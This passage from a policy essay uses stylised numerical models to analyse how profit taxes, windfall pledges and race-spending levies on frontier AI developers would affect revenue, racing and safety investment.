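s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, and the value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption. With deliberately cautious values, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

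Jones's full model starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction, which strikes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. The answer is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, but it depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Best spending (% of GDP per year) |
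|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP achieves 20% of the possible reduction | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

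These figures look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The model appears to weigh the whole benefit against a single year's cost. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the standard case justifies no spending, and the risk must exceed about 2.4 percent before any spending is worthwhile. An initial risk of 5 percent then justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a risk of 10 percent justifies 15.8 percent.

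The case for very large spending therefore depends on a risk of several percent. Many AI researchers would put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, although these estimates were not for the next ten years. The model also leaves out disasters short of extinction, which could justify safety work even if extinction were much less likely. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future.

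Jones's percentages can't serve as a target for individual developers. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times what Anthropic now spends on computing, and nobody knows how well safety researchers could use that much money. A government could more sensibly require developers to reach a certain result on outside tests, and raise that requirement as long as the next improvement seems worth its cost.

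### One failure or two

A developer that pays for all the harm it does may still race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market worth $10 billion goes to whichever of two developers arrives first. Each can spend $2 billion to hurry. If only one hurries, it is certain to win, and otherwise the odds are even. If neither hurries, each expects to make $5 billion. But a developer makes $8 billion if it hurries while its rival waits, and nothing if it waits while its rival hurries. Both therefore hurry, and each expects to make $3 billion.

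Now suppose that hurrying also does $1 billion of expected damage to the public, and that courts make the developer pay for all of it. Against a patient rival, hurrying still brings $7 billion, compared with $5 billion for waiting. Against a rival that hurries, it brings $2 billion, compared with nothing for waiting. Both developers still race because neither counts the loss it causes the other, even though the public is fully compensated. Full liability ends this race only if the expected damage exceeds $3 billion.

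Conversely, a sole developer with plenty of time would still skip the $10 million test, because most of the harm would fall on others.

The best-known early model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), combines racing with safety underinvestment. Each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

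With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), the value of letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. The leader therefore stays in front by keeping its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent.

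The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so pace and safety are a single target when capability is fixed. It gives safety no other drawback, so a team without rivals would choose perfect safety, and the model can't include the developer that skips the $10 million test. Pace and safety become separate targets if policy can change capability. If a limit on computing lowered x equally for both teams, the winner would be slower, but its lead, and therefore its safety, would stay the same.

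In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax two other assumptions. They let luck affect who wins, which generally makes the race safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. They also let the losers' systems cause disasters. Safety then depends on every team's effort, and each team has a reason to rely on the others. The teams free-ride because they share the harm, so a policy that only reduced the prize for winning would not stop them.

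Pace and safety are separate targets because slowing developers down may not be enough to close the safety gap. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slower developer, most of the computing freed from capabilities work goes to serving customers. This is only an example, but a profit-seeking company would probably do the same. If a government slowed the race and developers' monitors still caught no more planted violations than before, the government would need a separate instrument for safety.

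## Test whether a single profit tax can serve all three aims

Even a government that could measure rents, racing and safety effort perfectly would need to know how developers respond to a tax. The example below shows these responses for two developers, using invented numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Two developers and one prize

Two identical developers compete for a market worth 128 (billions of dollars, say) to whichever wins it. Each chooses how much to spend on racing, x, and on safety, q. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total race spending. If it wins, it keeps the prize with probability q/(1 + q). Otherwise its system causes a disaster and the prize is worth nothing. Both developers bear their costs whether they win or lose, and those costs include a normal return, so any expected profit is rent. If the rival spends y on racing, a developer expects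 to make

x/(x + y) × q/(1 + q) × 128 − x − q

Each extra unit of safety spending raises the chance of keeping the prize by 1/(1 + q)². For a developer with an even chance of winning, that increase is worth 64/(1 + q)². The developer keeps adding safety until this gain falls to the one unit it costs, at q = 7. The risk of disaster is then 1 in 8.

With that risk, winning is worth 112 on average. Each extra unit of race spending raises a developer's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², or 1/(4x) when both developers spend the same. The expected gain from that unit, 112/(4x), equals its cost of 1 at x = 28, so total race spending is 56. Each developer spends a quarter of the prize, which is the standard result for the basic contest of this kind, as Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014) show in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*.

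Each developer expects to make 56 − 28 − 7 = 21. If both halved their race spending, their odds of winning would stay the same and each would save 14, but neither gains by doing so alone. Safety spending is also too low if a disaster would hurt anyone else, because each developer spends only enough to protect its own prize.

### A cash-flow tax collects rent and changes nothing else

A cash-flow tax lets firms deduct all their spending at once and refunds the tax value of their losses. At a rate of 75 percent, the government takes 96 of the prize and pays back three quarters of what each developer spent, including the loser. The developer now expects to make

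0.25 × [x/(x + y) × q/(1 + q) × 128 − x − q]

The tax cuts every possible profit to a quarter of what it was, so the choices that were most profitable before the tax still are. For the last unit of race spending, both the cost and the return fall from 1 to 0.25. Race spending stays at 56, safety at 7 each and the risk of disaster at 12.5 percent, while the government collects 31.5, which is 75 percent of the developers' combined profit of 42.

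That revenue is an average. The government always pays 52.5 in refunds but receives its 96 only if there is no disaster, so it gains 43.5 seven times out of eight and loses 52.5 the other time. Morrow (2017), in *Government as Investor*, compares a government in this position to an investment partner, which puts up part of the capital and shares in losses and gains. The economist E. C. Brown proposed the tax in 1948. The tax-policy site Austaxpolicy explains that it leaves the investor's percentage yield unchanged because the investor keeps a smaller share of the profit but has put in an equally smaller share of the money.

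The result holds for any formulas for winning and safety, because the tax would scale down any profit formula in the same way. But it requires developers to trust that they will receive the refunds and to care only about money.

Boadway and Keen (2009) point out in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* that a government can tax rents at almost 100 percent without changing behaviour. This makes a cash-flow tax attractive for collecting rents but useless for reducing racing or safety underinvestment. Its column in the matrix of instruments and targets therefore has a positive entry for revenue and zeros for racing and safety. Under a cash-flow tax, a developer without profits pays nothing and receives a refund.

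### Without deductions, the tax slows the race and weakens safety

Suppose the government takes 75 percent of the winner's prize and gives no relief for costs. The prize is worth 32 after tax, but each unit of racing or safety costs as much as before. The gain from extra safety is now 16/(1 + q)² per unit, so developers stop at q = 3 and the risk of disaster doubles to 25 percent. Winning is worth 24 on average, each developer spends a quarter of that on racing, and total race spending falls from 56 to 12. The government has a 75 percent chance of collecting 96, or 72 on average.

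This windfall tax without deductions raises more than twice as much as the cash-flow tax and removes most of the racing. But a developer that would keep only 32 has less reason to protect the prize than one that would keep 128.

Without a tax, the prize brings in 112 on average and the developers spend 70, which leaves 42. With the windfall tax, the prize brings in 96 and they spend 18, which leaves 78 for the developers and the government together. The tax therefore gains society 36 but raises the risk of disaster by 12.5 percentage points. Society loses overall if a disaster would do more than 288 of harm to outsiders, a little over twice the value of the prize. People who support the tax because AI disasters could be enormous therefore have reason to be wary of it.

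Many real profit taxes fall between these two cases, because a profitable firm can deduct its costs while a firm that fails gets little or nothing back. In Boadway and Keen's mining example, exploration costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. If the government lets successful explorers deduct their $10 million and takes the other $150 million, nobody will explore, since success earns nothing and failure loses $10 million. The government can take at most $60 million from a success without deterring exploration, because a one in ten chance of keeping a $90 million profit then just offsets the nine in ten chance of losing $10 million.

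Resource economists try to avoid discouraging exploration in this way, but some supporters of the tax want the same effect in order to slow a wasteful race. Chowdhury and Sheremeta restate an older model in which only the winner can deduct its costs. At a tax rate of 75 percent, each player spends a seventh of the prize, compared with a quarter without the tax. If neither player could deduct costs, each would spend a sixteenth.

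The table applies the same three treatments to the two developers. In the third row, a developer can deduct its costs only if it wins and avoids a disaster.

| Tax at 75 percent | Total race spending | Safety spending (each) | Disaster risk | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 56 | 7 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Cash-flow tax | 56 | 7 | 12.5% | 31.5 |
| Deductions for a successful winner only | 27.5 | 4.8 | 17.3% | 67.9 |
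| Windfall tax without deductions | 12 | 3 | 25% | 72 |

Before rounding, total race spending in every row equals q × (1 + q), and the risk of disaster is 1/(1 + q), because each tax treats a dollar of racing and a dollar of safety alike, so developers balance the two in the same way. A government that wants race spending of 20 must accept safety of 4 and a 20 percent risk of disaster, whichever of these taxes it uses. Changing the deductions can change the amounts of racing and safety, but not the relationship between them.

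### One tax rate, several targets

The next table shows what a windfall tax without deductions does at different rates.

| Tax rate (rounded) | Total race spending | Disaster risk | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 30 | 16.7% | 46.7 |
| 61% | 20 | 20% | 62.4 |
| 75% | 12 | 25% | 72 |
| 86% | 6 | 33.3% | 73.3 |
| 94% | 2 | 50% | 60 |

In this example, raising the tax both increases revenue and slows the race, up to a rate of about 82 percent. Less racing doesn't reduce revenue, because the government taxes the prize and not the race spending. Above that rate, revenue falls because disasters destroy more of the prizes. Gordon and Patel argue that raising revenue and slowing the race conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. Their argument fits a tax on computing or tokens.

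A single tax rate can move race spending and revenue in the right direction but may not bring both to chosen levels. To cut race spending to 12, a government has to set the rate at 75 percent, which raises 72 even if it needs only 50. If it also wants to keep the risk of disaster at 12.5 percent, no positive rate will work.

The government could keep a single tax but allow deductions for safety spending and not for race spending. With a 75 percent tax that refunds three quarters of safety spending only, each developer goes back to spending 7 on safety, total race spending is 14, and expected revenue is 73.5. These results are much better than those of the plain windfall tax. But the tax now has two settings, and it has the same effect as a cash-flow tax plus a charge on race spending. The tax office would also have to distinguish race spending from safety spending, which is the measurement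 problem that a plain profit tax seemed to avoid. And the 7 that each developer spends on safety is still only what it chooses to spend to protect its own prize.

### How much depends on the model

In the example, developers spend separately on racing and safety and can cut both. Suppose instead that each has already committed 35 to computing power and can only choose how to divide it between them. A windfall tax then cuts the profit from every division by the same proportion, so the developers still put 28 into racing and 7 into safety. The government collects 84, and neither the pace nor the risk changes. Anthropic may be partly in this position, since it probably can't cancel most of its computing contracts. Over a longer period, a developer facing the tax would sign smaller contracts.

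When speed and safety share one budget, a smaller prize might make developers safer, because slower racing can free resources for safety. A smaller prize has a similar effect if the danger comes mainly from haste, as in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three developers each decide how much of their computing to put into capabilities research, while safety always gets 5 percent. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If they survive, each keeps a company of some value and one also wins a prize. When the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the developers put 50 percent of their computing into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Reducing the prize to a quarter of the total lowers research to 8.4 percent of computing and the probability of catastrophe to 48.7 percent.

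That reduction is equivalent to taxing away two thirds of the prize and leaving the rest of each company's value untaxed. Developers then have less to gain from hurrying but still have a company to protect, and in this model they cannot cut safety. A tax that took the same share of the prize and of the companies' other value would have no effect on their haste, even without deductions. The only downside of haste in the model is the added risk of catastrophe, so developers have no spending to deduct.

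Gan chose the starting figures to illustrate a scenario, so 48.7 percent is not a forecast and matters less than the direction of the result. A windfall tax reduces the risk if developers can't cut safety and haste is the main danger, but increases it if they can cut safety and do so because the tax leaves them less to lose. A government that doesn't know which case is closer to the truth can't rely on a profit tax to reduce the risk, but it could make the first case more likely by requiring a minimum amount of safety work.

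### Would a profit tax slow a real race?

The argument for using a profit tax to slow the race is that a smaller prize gives developers less reason to spend on speed. In the example, this holds for taxes that leave some costs without relief, but not for a true cash-flow tax.

One reply is that money will move to rivals who don't pay the tax. If only one of the two developers pays the windfall tax and the other continues to spend 28 on racing, the taxed developer can't break even at any level of race spending, so it withdraws. Any other untaxed companies keep racing without it. Governments have reason to worry about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it down, especially when other countries don't seem to be taking comparable steps.

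A cash-flow tax on one developer would not drive it out of the race. Its best choices, including how much to spend, stay the same whatever its rival pays, and its investors earn the same percentage on the money they put in. But the company as a whole keeps only a quarter of its profit, so it has a strong reason to move its valuable assets to another country and earn the profit there if it can.

Another reply is that developers also race for power, prestige or a mission. Chowdhury and Sheremeta mention laboratory contests in which people valued winning for its own sake, although such contests are very different from an AI company. Suppose that 24 of the 128 comes from motives like these, which no government can tax. A 75 percent windfall tax still slows the race, but only to 20 instead of 12.

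The effect on the cash-flow tax is worse, because the government pays three quarters of the cost of pursuing power but takes none of the power. Developers behave as if the prize were 104 + 4 × 24 = 200, and race spending rises from 56 to 90. Safety spending also rises, to 9 per developer, because developers have more to protect. On average, the government pays out 10.8 more in refunds than it collects. The tax is therefore neutral only when developers want nothing but money, and it subsidises racing when they also want something else.

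A profit tax may not deter a founder who cares mostly about reaching advanced AI before anyone else, but outside investors presumably want a return and will supply less money if a tax reduces it. The tax is therefore least likely to slow companies that can pay for their AI work from other businesses, or whose founders control the votes.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative called the Windfall Clause, in which AI developers would pledge to donate a large part of their profits if they became extremely large. The expected cost of signing is low because profits that large are unlikely. The main purpose was to share the gains from AI, but supporters also hope the pledge would reduce racing by making winning less valuable and losing less painful.

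*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the windfall pledge to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. An enmity of 0.5 means that a team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. At that enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40 percent risk of disaster.

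Suppose both teams pledge half the prize and each regards donated money as 60 percent as good as money it keeps. A safe victory is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 to the winner and 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 to the loser. Losing is therefore about 69 percent as good as winning, up from 50 percent. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.31. Safety rises to 0.96 and the risk of disaster falls to 4 percent. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.6 to about 0.77.

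The outcome depends on how much the teams value the donations. If they consider donated money worthless, the pledge halves what both the winner and the loser get, and the risk stays at 40 percent. Bova and colleagues find that, in a typical two-firm case, firms would willingly pledge the whole prize as long as they value donated money at least 60 percent as much as money they keep. They also find that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous.

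These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Without that condition, investors could favour a developer that had not signed. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner with enough power might break its promise.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that winners and losers would value the donations equally, arguing that chief executives would in practice decide where the money goes. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10 percent of a company has 10 percent of the profits to spend. With half the profits pledged, the founder has 5 percent to spend personally and also directs the pledged 50 percent. That could make winning more valuable to someone with political ambitions, and a rival with opposite views would have more reason to fear losing.

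In the race model, suppose the winner values the pledged half as highly as its own money and the loser gets nothing from it. Winning safely is again worth 1, but a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.25. Effective enmity is then 0.75, so safety drops to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent. The same pledge can therefore nearly eliminate the danger or increase it by half, depending on who controls the money.

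One commenter replied that the original proposal would pay the money into a trust outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would probably have a large say in designing one. The post suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. Equal cash payments to everyone would be one way, though they could be hard to organise.

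A compulsory tax avoids this problem because a legislature decides how to spend the revenue. But it gives up some of the benefit that Bova and colleagues find, unless developers care how the government spends the money. If developers don't care, a tax that takes the same share from winners and losers has no effect on safety in Bova and colleagues' model.

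## Choose a tax that collects AI rents

A government can't rely on a profit tax to slow the race or make developers safer, so it should choose one based on how much revenue it raises and how little it interferes with those two goals. Economists have proposed several taxes that fall only on rents. The most important difference between them is how they treat a developer that loses money.

### Why rents can bear a high rate

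Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could pay their way if AI took over most work. In the first of their two stages, wages shrink as a share of the economy but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems absorb more and more resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, and the most they can raise this way, as a share of output, is

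L / (1 + εL)

where L is labor's share of income and ε measures how much people cut back their work when taxes reduce their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum drops from 46 percent of output when labor earns 60 percent of income to less than 10 percent when it earns 10 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would make up most of the difference with taxes on consumption, but they favor heavy taxes on rents at every stage. In their model, businesses combine capital that people can build more of, such as computers, with a fixed factor, such as land. Taxing the return on computers leads people to build fewer of them, but taxing the return on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the rate can approach 100 percent. The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits and to other assets that nobody can reproduce, perhaps including some datasets.

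Unlike land, a frontier model costs money to build, so a high tax rate is safe only if investors first recover their costs and earn a normal return.

Rents may also be too small at first to meet the government's needs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models the transition and finds that near the start, the government must tax both profits and workers whose skills AI makes more valuable. Later, a profit tax alone is enough. In the same model, a competitive AI industry with redistribution leaves all workers better off than a monopoly does, so a government shouldn't protect rents in order to tax them.

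### Why compute and token taxes are poor substitutes

Korinek and Lockwood classify compute taxes and robot taxes as taxes on capital. They classify taxes on tokens, digital services and robot services as consumption taxes, provided that only final consumers pay them.

A tax on business inputs changes how companies produce things. Suppose a delivery company can plan its routes with $90 of computing or $100 of other resources. A 20 percent compute tax raises the cost of computing to $108, so the company chooses the other method, wasting $10 of resources, and the government collects nothing. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under fairly general conditions, a government should avoid such distortions and tax final consumption instead. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore collect a token tax through a sales or value-added tax that exempts businesses. But this tax isn't aimed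 at rents either, since a household pays the same tax on tokens from a struggling developer as on tokens from a very profitable one.

Compute taxes become more useful in the second stage, when taxes on wages and consumption no longer reach most of the economy. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of that stage, an AI system owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from it. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow, so the best annual rate depends on how much people prefer consuming today to consuming next year. Under common estimates of that preference, the rate is about 4 percent of the capital.

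Other economists would tax AI earlier. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes work in which a tax on AI becomes better than a tax on ordinary capital once office workers are worse off than manual workers. The argument depends on governments having no more efficient way to redistribute income.

Korinek and Lockwood's first footnote sets aside taxes meant to steer behavior, including those meant to reduce existential risk, so their ranking applies only to the revenue target. They object that a compute tax would discourage investment in AI infrastructure, but a government trying to slow a race might want exactly that. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and Lockwood's working paper notes that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

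In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025), an economist at Harvard Business School, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but finds this less radical, since most rich countries already have them. He is more willing to tax capital. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and company profits even though standard theory advises against it. He thinks they do so because these taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, which may be worth far more than the investment they discourage, though he does not estimate that benefit. He also doubts that a large universal basic income is the best use of the revenue and would rather subsidize work.

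### Cash-flow taxes

*Why Europe should strategise on the U.S. DBCFT debate, and fast* (Maarten de Wilde, Wolters Kluwer, 2026) gives an example of a 25 percent cash-flow tax. A company invests $1,000 and gets a $250 refund. A year later the investment brings in $1,100, and the company pays $275 in tax. It has put in $750 of its own money and kept $825, a return of 10 percent, the same as without the tax. The government has also earned 10 percent on its $250.

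If the normal return is 10 percent, this project earns no rent and the government collects none. If the project brings in $1,500 instead, the rent is $400 and the company pays $375 in tax. That is $100 more than the government needs to earn a normal return on its refund, so it collects a quarter of the rent.

The tax can't also allow a deduction for interest. If the company borrowed the $1,000 and deducted $100 of interest, its tax on the $1,100 would fall from $275 to $250, and the government would in effect have given it an interest-free loan. Korinek and Lockwood note that American companies can sometimes combine fast write-offs with interest deductions, which can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Two senators' proposals would deny certain AI data centers the immediate write-off of equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. That would move the system further from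 a cash-flow tax, whereas ending the interest deduction would bring it closer.

Refunds for losses are the hardest part politically. OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have entitled it to a refund of about $2.7 billion at a 25 percent rate, and more if it was also buying equipment. Devereux (2024), in *An Excess Profits Tax*, suggests letting companies set such losses against their ordinary corporation tax. That works for Google but not for a developer that owes no corporation tax.

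Companies can avoid the tax by moving profits out of the taxed business or costs into it. At a rate of 75 percent, a developer that overpays an untaxed sister company by $1 billion for computing saves $750 million in tax. It can also transfer the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay royalties for using them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that this part of the profit stays mobile no matter where the servers are. Governments can tax royalties as they leave the country, but treaties commonly cap the rate between the low single digits and the mid-teens.

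Devereux, an Oxford economist, would solve this by taxing companies where their customers are, because a company can move its patents more easily than its customers. His proposed British tax would apply to sales in the United Kingdom minus costs there, alongside the existing corporation tax. If a company pays an inflated price to import the right to use a model, the tax on the import cancels the extra deduction. Devereux estimates very roughly that each percentage point of the tax would raise £5 billion a year if it covered the whole economy. Taxing only a few large companies would leave a loophole, because an exempt company could import something tax-free and resell it to a taxed company, which would deduct the price.

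This design suits countries that buy AI better than countries that build it. The two invented developers together spend 70 on racing and safety, and the prize is worth 112 on average after allowing for disasters. Suppose they spend all of the 70 at home but earn half of the prize abroad. At a rate of 75 percent, their home government refunds 52.5 and collects only 42. If other countries have the same tax, those countries collect the other 42, and the developers behave as they would without a tax. If other countries don't, nobody taxes the foreign sales, the home government subsidizes the race to win them, and race spending rises from 56 to about 147. Devereux expects a stronger currency to cancel the advantage to exporters when a tax covers the whole economy, but a tax on a few AI companies would hardly move the exchange rate.

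### Equity allowances and threshold taxes

An allowance for corporate equity can tax the same rents without refunds at the start. The company writes off its investment gradually, as under an ordinary profit tax, and also deducts a normal return on the shareholders' money it has not yet written off. For example, if a company invests $1,000 of shareholders' money, the normal return is 10 percent and the write-off takes two years, it deducts $600 in the first year ($500 of the investment plus a $100 allowance) and $550 in the second ($500 plus $50). At a discount rate of 10 percent, those deductions are worth $1,000 on the day of the investment, the same as deducting everything at once. Any other write-off schedule has the same present value, because a slower write-off brings a larger allowance.

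De Wilde prefers this design because the government doesn't share the risk of private investments. He also says it would tax the profit in his $1,100 example at an average rate of 25 percent, compared with zero for the cash-flow tax. But if the normal return is 10 percent, the allowance offsets the whole $100 profit, so this tax is also zero.

Protecting the government from risk makes the tax less neutral, because a developer that fails never earns the profits it needs to use its deductions. To be neutral, the tax must let companies carry losses forward with interest and must refund the tax value of any unused losses if they close, which exposes the government to the same risk. Partial relief makes the tax less distorting. If a failed developer recovers half the tax value of its costs, perhaps by selling its losses to a profitable company, a 75 percent tax leaves the two developers' race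 spending at 37.5 and the risk of disaster at 15 percent. Without any relief, spending is 27.5 and the risk is 17.3 percent.

The main way to avoid this tax is to claim the allowance on the same money more than once. For example, a parent company puts $1 billion into a subsidiary, which puts it into another, and each company claims the allowance. Lawmakers can prevent this by excluding a company's shares in other companies when calculating its allowance.

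A simpler excess-profits tax exempts profits up to a threshold, such as 20 percent of the capital invested, and taxes the rest. (Devereux also calls his cash-flow tax an excess-profits tax.) The $1,000 investment that brings in $1,500 makes a profit of $500. The first $200 is exempt, and a 25 percent tax on the remaining $300 takes $75.

A threshold is hard to set when projects differ in risk. The hypothetical $10 billion project from earlier has an even chance of failure, so investors need a $22 billion payout if it succeeds, and they would get $30 billion. With a 20 percent threshold and no relief for failure, $12 billion of the payout is exempt and $18 billion is taxable. At any rate above 44 percent, investors keep less than $22 billion and won't fund the project. A threshold of 120 percent would protect them, but it would also exempt a monopoly that doubled its money every year without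 risk. Companies can also avoid a threshold tax by buying other businesses at inflated prices, which increases their measured capital, or by spreading a large profit over several years.

### A tax paid in company stock

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares, with the amount kept too small to give the government control. Besides collecting rents, they want the tax to compensate people whose work trained the models, share the gains with displaced workers, and give the public a say in how companies deal with biased algorithms.

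In an interview for Tax Notes' *Taxing Generative AI*, Bearer-Friend gives a hypothetical rate of 10 percent of a company's outstanding stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue 10 million more to a public fund, which would then own about 9.1 percent of the company. Nobody has to value the company, and it doesn't need cash to pay the tax. The tax also reaches companies that make losses, unlike income tax, which didn't matter much to Amazon and Facebook until after they became dominant. If the company does badly, the public's stake loses value, so no refunds are needed. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares pay most if AI succeeds and wages collapse.

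A government that buys shares gets the insurance but probably not the rents. A 10 percent stake in Anthropic would cost $150 billion at its $1.5 trillion listing value. That price already reflects the profits buyers expect, so the government could expect only a normal return.

Companies would try to avoid a stock tax by falling outside the definition of an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the Treasury write and revise the definition. They also consider letting companies put their AI business into a subsidiary and hand over shares in the subsidiary instead. This would spare Google's other businesses, but Google could move value out of the subsidiary, which would have no other outside shareholders to object. Taking the same kind of shares that private investors already hold is safer, because a company can't easily cheat the public fund without cheating those investors too.

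A more basic objection is that the tax is expropriation. In theory, an unexpected tax on existing capital is very efficient because nobody can undo past investments. But Korinek and Lockwood reject it as impractical, partly because a government that has done it once will be tempted to do it again. They say that public shareholdings avoid this problem, but that is much less true of shares the government takes as a tax than of shares it buys.

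Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue in court that the tax takes their property without compensation. In reply, they cite *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses had to pay in shells. They also argue that issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones but doesn't confiscate them. That distinction may matter in court, but shareholders lose the same amount whether their shares are diluted or confiscated.

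The tax may also miss the people who received the rents. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at the November listing paid for the profits they expected. A surprise tax would take part of their investment even if they would otherwise have earned only a normal return, while early backers who had already sold would lose nothing. A new cash-flow tax has a similar problem, because it taxes the proceeds of past spending without having refunded any of that spending. The government could correct this by giving each developer an opening deduction for its past investment.

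Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that diluting shareholders would reduce investment and delay AI progress, which they think is a smaller harm than those the tax addresses. The size of the effect depends on whether investors expect the government to take more shares later. If it takes shares only once, before the developers spend anything, their best choices don't change, because the plan that maximizes the company's value also maximizes the value of the owners' remaining stake. But Bearer-Friend says in the interview that the tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares. The public would then keep its percentage without contributing to the company's growth. For a developer that raises all its money by selling shares, such a tax is equivalent to a windfall tax without deductions.

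With a public share of 9.1 percent, race spending falls from 56 to 51 and the risk of disaster rises from 12.5 to 13.1 percent. Senator Sanders's bill would require half the equity, according to *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026). If investors expected the government to take half of whichever company won, race spending would fall to 26 and the risk would rise to 17.7 percent.

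### Which tax disturbs racing and safety least

To make the comparison fair, every tax in the next table raises the same amount, 30 from the two developers on average. The threshold is 20 percentage points above the normal return.

| Tax | Rate or public share | Total race spending | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax with full refunds | 71% | 56 | 12.5% |
| One-time stock tax before any spending | 71% | 56 | 12.5% |
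| Threshold tax, no relief for failure | 38% | 51 | 13.1% |
| Equity allowance, half relief for failure | 45% | 50 | 13.2% |
| Equity allowance, no relief for failure | 36% | 48 | 13.5% |
| Stock tax repeated on new shares | 27% | 40 | 14.7% |

The cash-flow tax ranks first, as long as developers care only about money and the tax reaches their foreign sales. An equity allowance with full relief for losses would do equally well. The one-time stock tax ranks second because it works only if investors believe the government won't impose it again. The government would also have to take 71 percent of the shares to raise 30, so it would have to accept non-voting shares to avoid taking control. As a shareholder, it would profit from the developers it regulates.

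An equity allowance with partial relief ranks next. The threshold tax does slightly better in the table only because both developers there face the same risks and report their costs honestly, so in practice it probably ranks below the equity allowance. The repeated stock tax ranks last.

The differences are modest at this level of revenue but grow as the government tries to raise more. The developers' rents total only 42 without a tax, so a neutral tax can't raise more than that. A 75 percent equity allowance with no relief for failure raises 67.9, partly because developers waste less on racing. A government that needs the money, or has no other way to slow the race, might reasonably choose the less neutral tax.

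A government might also choose a less neutral tax if legislators refuse to send refunds to companies that lose billions, or if voters would see those refunds as a gift to the rich. Weinzierl's argument about legitimacy is strongest here. Another reason to choose one is that full refunds subsidize racing by a founder who wants power as well as profit. But each of the less neutral taxes in the table also reduces spending on safety, so a government that chooses one has more reason to require a minimum amount of safety work.

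## Choose an instrument that slows racing

The taxes that collect rents best don't affect racing, so a government that wants to slow racing needs another instrument. The most direct one is a charge on what developers spend on speed.

### A levy on race spending

Suppose the government charges the two invented developers a 100 percent levy on race spending, so that each unit of racing costs them 2. Each developer now spends until the expected gain from the last unit, 112/(4x), equals 2 instead of 1, which happens at x = 14. Total race spending halves from 56 to 28. The levy doesn't apply to safety spending, which stays at 7 per developer, so the risk of disaster stays at 12.5 percent.

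Each developer saves 14 in race spending and pays 14 in levy, so its expected profit is still 21. The government collects 28, money the developers had been spending to cancel out each other's efforts.

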